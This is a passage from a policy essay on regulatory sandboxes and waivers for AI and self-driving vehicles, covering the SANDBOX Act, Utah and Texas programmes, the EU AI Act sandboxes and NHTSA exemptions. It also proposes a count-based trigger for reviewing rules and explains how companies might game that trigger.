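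An applicant would have to describe the foreseeable risks, explain how it would reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. OSTP would pass the application to the agency responsible for the regulation, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If the agency did not answer, OSTP would presume the agency had no objection and could go ahead.

This default favours the applicant at the public's expense. If an agency has the staff to review only 40 applications by the deadline but receives 60, OSTP could treat the other 20 as unopposed even though nobody at the agency has read them. The deadline protects companies from the kind of delay that small refineries have endured, but the bill could instead protect them by sending late cases to an independent reviewer.

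A company could also appeal a refusal to OSTP, which would make the final decision, according to Kraus's *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026). OSTP could file its own applications and then decide its own appeals. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to this power to override agencies. Cruz replied to such worries at a hearing by saying that a sandbox "is not a free pass".

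Each waiver would last up to two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years. The programme would end after twelve years, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*.

According to LexBlog, companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and report regularly on how many consumers the product affected, what risks emerged and what benefits it brought. OSTP would send Congress a yearly list of regulations to repeal or amend, and Congress could act on it by simple majority votes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* adds that Congress would learn how often agencies had waived each rule.

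That is more than most waiver programmes offer, and Congress could amend a rule precisely instead of cancelling it. But the evidence would be biased towards repeal. The companies that apply are likely to be confident in their products, and they would behave carefully while officials were watching and could end the waiver. After a repeal, careless companies would have the same freedom without having to report anything. The number of waivers would also be a poor measure of demand, because OSTP could add to it by filing applications itself.

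Some waivers would hide the harm they cause. Kraus notes that the Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit. If an agency waived its detailed rules on those explanations, rejected applicants would find it harder to spot mistakes, and the lender would probably receive fewer complaints. The low number of reported incidents would then be a result of the waiver, so it would not be evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

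The bill could improve the evidence by staggering the waivers. If an agency approved 20 similar applicants, it could let 10 start immediately and 10 a year later, and collect the same figures from all of them.

### State and European sandboxes

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, set up in 2024, can sign agreements that relax state rules for a company for a year, and can extend each agreement once. It had signed only a handful by early 2026. One of the first was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. Another, announced in January 2026, allows Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so the AI's decisions are compared with a doctor's before the company gets more freedom.

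Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots in 2025, after the state's sandbox office had studied them. The law requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. This is a rare case of a sandbox office helping to add duties for companies. But the legislature acted within months of the ElizaChat agreement, so it probably relied more on the office's research and interviews than on results from the trial.

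Texas started its programme in January 2026. Companies can test a system for up to three years without some of the licences that state law requires, but the state's bans on certain uses of AI still apply. Participants must report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what users think of it. The state's technology department must report yearly to the legislature on the number of participants and recommend changes to the law. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, so lawmakers have had little chance to act on the programme's results.

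The EU's version relaxes the rules less. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave every member state until August 2026 to set up a sandbox. A company in a sandbox must still meet the Act's requirements and remains liable for any harm, but authorities may not fine it for breaking those requirements if it follows their guidance in good faith. When it leaves, it receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. National authorities must report each year on what they learned, including whether the Act itself needs revision.

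Spain began early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. Their suppliers had to assess their own systems against the Act and document the results. The pilot led to practical guides, which Spain published that December, but it did not change the Act. The guides may be more useful than a change to the Act for a small company that is willing to comply but cannot work out how.

### Cars without steering wheels

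American vehicle safety standards are written for cars with human drivers, so they cover mirrors, brake pedals and windscreen wipers, which a self-driving car may not need. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt a manufacturer from particular standards for up to two years at a time. The manufacturer usually has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and it can sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

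NHTSA first used this power for a self-driving vehicle in February 2020, when it let Nuro build up to 5,000 small delivery robots over two years, though Nuro built far fewer. The robots carried no people, so they did not need mirrors or an ordinary windscreen. Nuro had to report on how they operated and consult the communities where it used them.

In August 2025 the agency gave Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, an exemption for a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency used a separate programme for research and demonstrations, which it had opened to American-built vehicles that spring. Zoox had to remove any statement that the vehicles met the federal standards.

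NHTSA has begun to change the standards. It probably learned enough from the exemption requests themselves, since each one listed the standards that made no sense without a driver. The performance of exempt vehicles on the road apparently did not prompt the changes. NHTSA amended its crash-protection rules in 2022 to allow for vehicles without manual controls, but it had proposed that amendment in March 2020, weeks after the Nuro decision, when there were hardly any results to learn from. In September 2025 it announced plans to revise standards for wipers, gear displays and lights.

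The cap of 2,500 vehicles limits the harm from a bad decision but also limits what officials can learn. Suppose a company deploys all 2,500 and each drives 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 125 million miles. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet of average safety would be involved in one or two deaths a year. If the fleet had no deaths in a year, its true rate could still plausibly be twice the average. Injuries are far more common, so NHTSA could use them to judge the fleet much sooner. The agency could also raise the cap in stages as the evidence improves.

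The table compares the programmes.

| Programme | Participants | What they owe | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | None, because it is a proposal | Incident reports within 72 hours and regular reports on risks and benefits | OSTP would recommend repeals and amendments yearly |
| Utah | A handful by early 2026 | Terms set in each agreement | A 2025 law added duties for mental-health chatbots |
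| Texas | No full year of results yet | Quarterly reports | No regular legislative session since it began |
| EU (Spain's pilot) | 12 systems | A documented self-assessment | New guides; the Act unchanged |
| Driverless-vehicle exemptions | Nuro and Zoox, among others | For Nuro, reports on operations | Crash-protection rules amended in 2022, on a proposal that predated most results |

### A number that triggers a review

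Governments tend to collect information about exceptions without deciding in advance what would make them act on it. A review trigger is a preset number of requests for exceptions to a requirement, above which the regulator must review the requirement and publish a decision to amend, keep or tighten it. To apply the trigger, the regulator records every request under the requirement it concerns, with the reason given and the outcome.

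The trigger should only start a review, because applicants may make many requests for different reasons. The requirement may be out of date. It may also be working as intended, as when dirty quarries wanted relief from the cost of clean water. Or applicants may have noticed that officials grant requests, as refineries did. Changing a rule automatically to match its exceptions would reward whoever asked most often, and the coal-plant exemptions that preceded repeal show that a government may welcome an excuse to loosen a rule.

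Suppose the hypothetical ninety-day test covers 200 models a year, and that a review starts when requests giving the same reason reach 10% of those models, or 20, within twelve months. The regulator's log might look like this:

| Requirement | Requests | Granted | Commonest reason | Requests giving that reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty days of code tests | 6 | 1 | The model writes very little code | 3 |
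| Sixty days of chat trials | 34 | 26 | The model has no chat window | 24 |
| An independent laboratory | 30 | 2 | The fee is too high | 22 |

Two requirements reach the trigger, the chat trials and the laboratory requirement. The regulator amends the chat trials by writing a separate test for models without a chat window, such as those that control factory robots. It now has two dozen requests to compare, so it can base the new test on the most thorough substitute that any developer managed. This meets Justice Marshall's objection to judging applicants one at a time. The regulator keeps the laboratory requirement because it knew about the fee when it wrote the rule, and it asks the legislature for money to help small developers pay.

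A serious incident under any exception should also start a review. Only six requests are made to skip the code tests, too few to prompt a review on their own. But suppose the one model excused from them later helps a criminal break into a hospital's network. The regulator would then probably tighten the grounds for skipping the tests.

That second trigger is essential for exemptions that cover a whole class, because nobody has to request them and a log of applications would therefore stay blank. In 1973 the EPA exempted ships from certain water-pollution requirements. According to Coglianese and colleagues, an official later explained that the agency had not thought the area important. For decades afterward, ships emptied ballast water into the Great Lakes, bringing in zebra mussels that clog pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year.

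The regulator also needs a deadline, perhaps six months. If it misses it, each further exception for the same reason could require the agency head's signature. That would inconvenience the agency more than the applicants, who did not cause the delay.

### How a company could game the trigger

A large developer that dislikes the independent laboratory could try to force a review. It could release 12 slightly different versions of one model and request a waiver for each, while two friendly companies file four requests apiece, bringing the total to 20. The regulator can prevent this by ignoring incomplete applications and counting each developer, together with any companies it owns, only once for each reason, so that the 20 requests count as three.

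Other companies would rather avoid a review. The makers of robot models may like their twenty-day substitute and worry that a new test would be harder, so they could describe the same problem in different words. If nine of them cite the lack of a chat window, eight cite sensor inputs and seven cite offline use, no reason reaches the threshold of 20. The regulator should therefore choose each request's category itself, and review any requirement that attracts requests for more than 15% of covered models, whatever the reasons. The 34 requests about chat trials come to 17%, which would trigger a review.

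If only granted waivers counted, an official could also avoid a review by refusing the twentieth applicant or suggesting a determination instead. The count should include refusals, determinations and requests that applicants withdrew after an informal warning, although officials could easily leave out the withdrawn requests.

### Small numbers

A percentage trigger works badly when a rule covers few systems, but it can distinguish a requirement that fits most systems from one that fits poorly when the rule covers many. Suppose a rule covers 200 systems and the trigger is 20 requests for the same reason, or 10%. If the requirement fits most systems well and each has an independent 5% chance of producing such a request, the chance of reaching 20 is well under 1%. If the requirement is a poor fit and the chance is 15% per system, the chance of reaching 20 is more than 98%.

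With 20 systems, 10% is only two requests. A well-fitting requirement would produce at least two in about 26% of years, so the agency would hold a pointless review roughly every four years. If it waited for five requests, it would almost never hold a pointless review, but it would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a poorly fitting requirement in any one year.

Most federal agencies are in this position. NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services each have too few high-impact uses of AI to learn much from their own waivers. The government as a whole has hundreds, so OMB, which already receives the waiver reports, is the right body to keep the log. It would also have to start collecting refusals and determinations, and sort these and the waivers by the safeguard the agency wanted to avoid.
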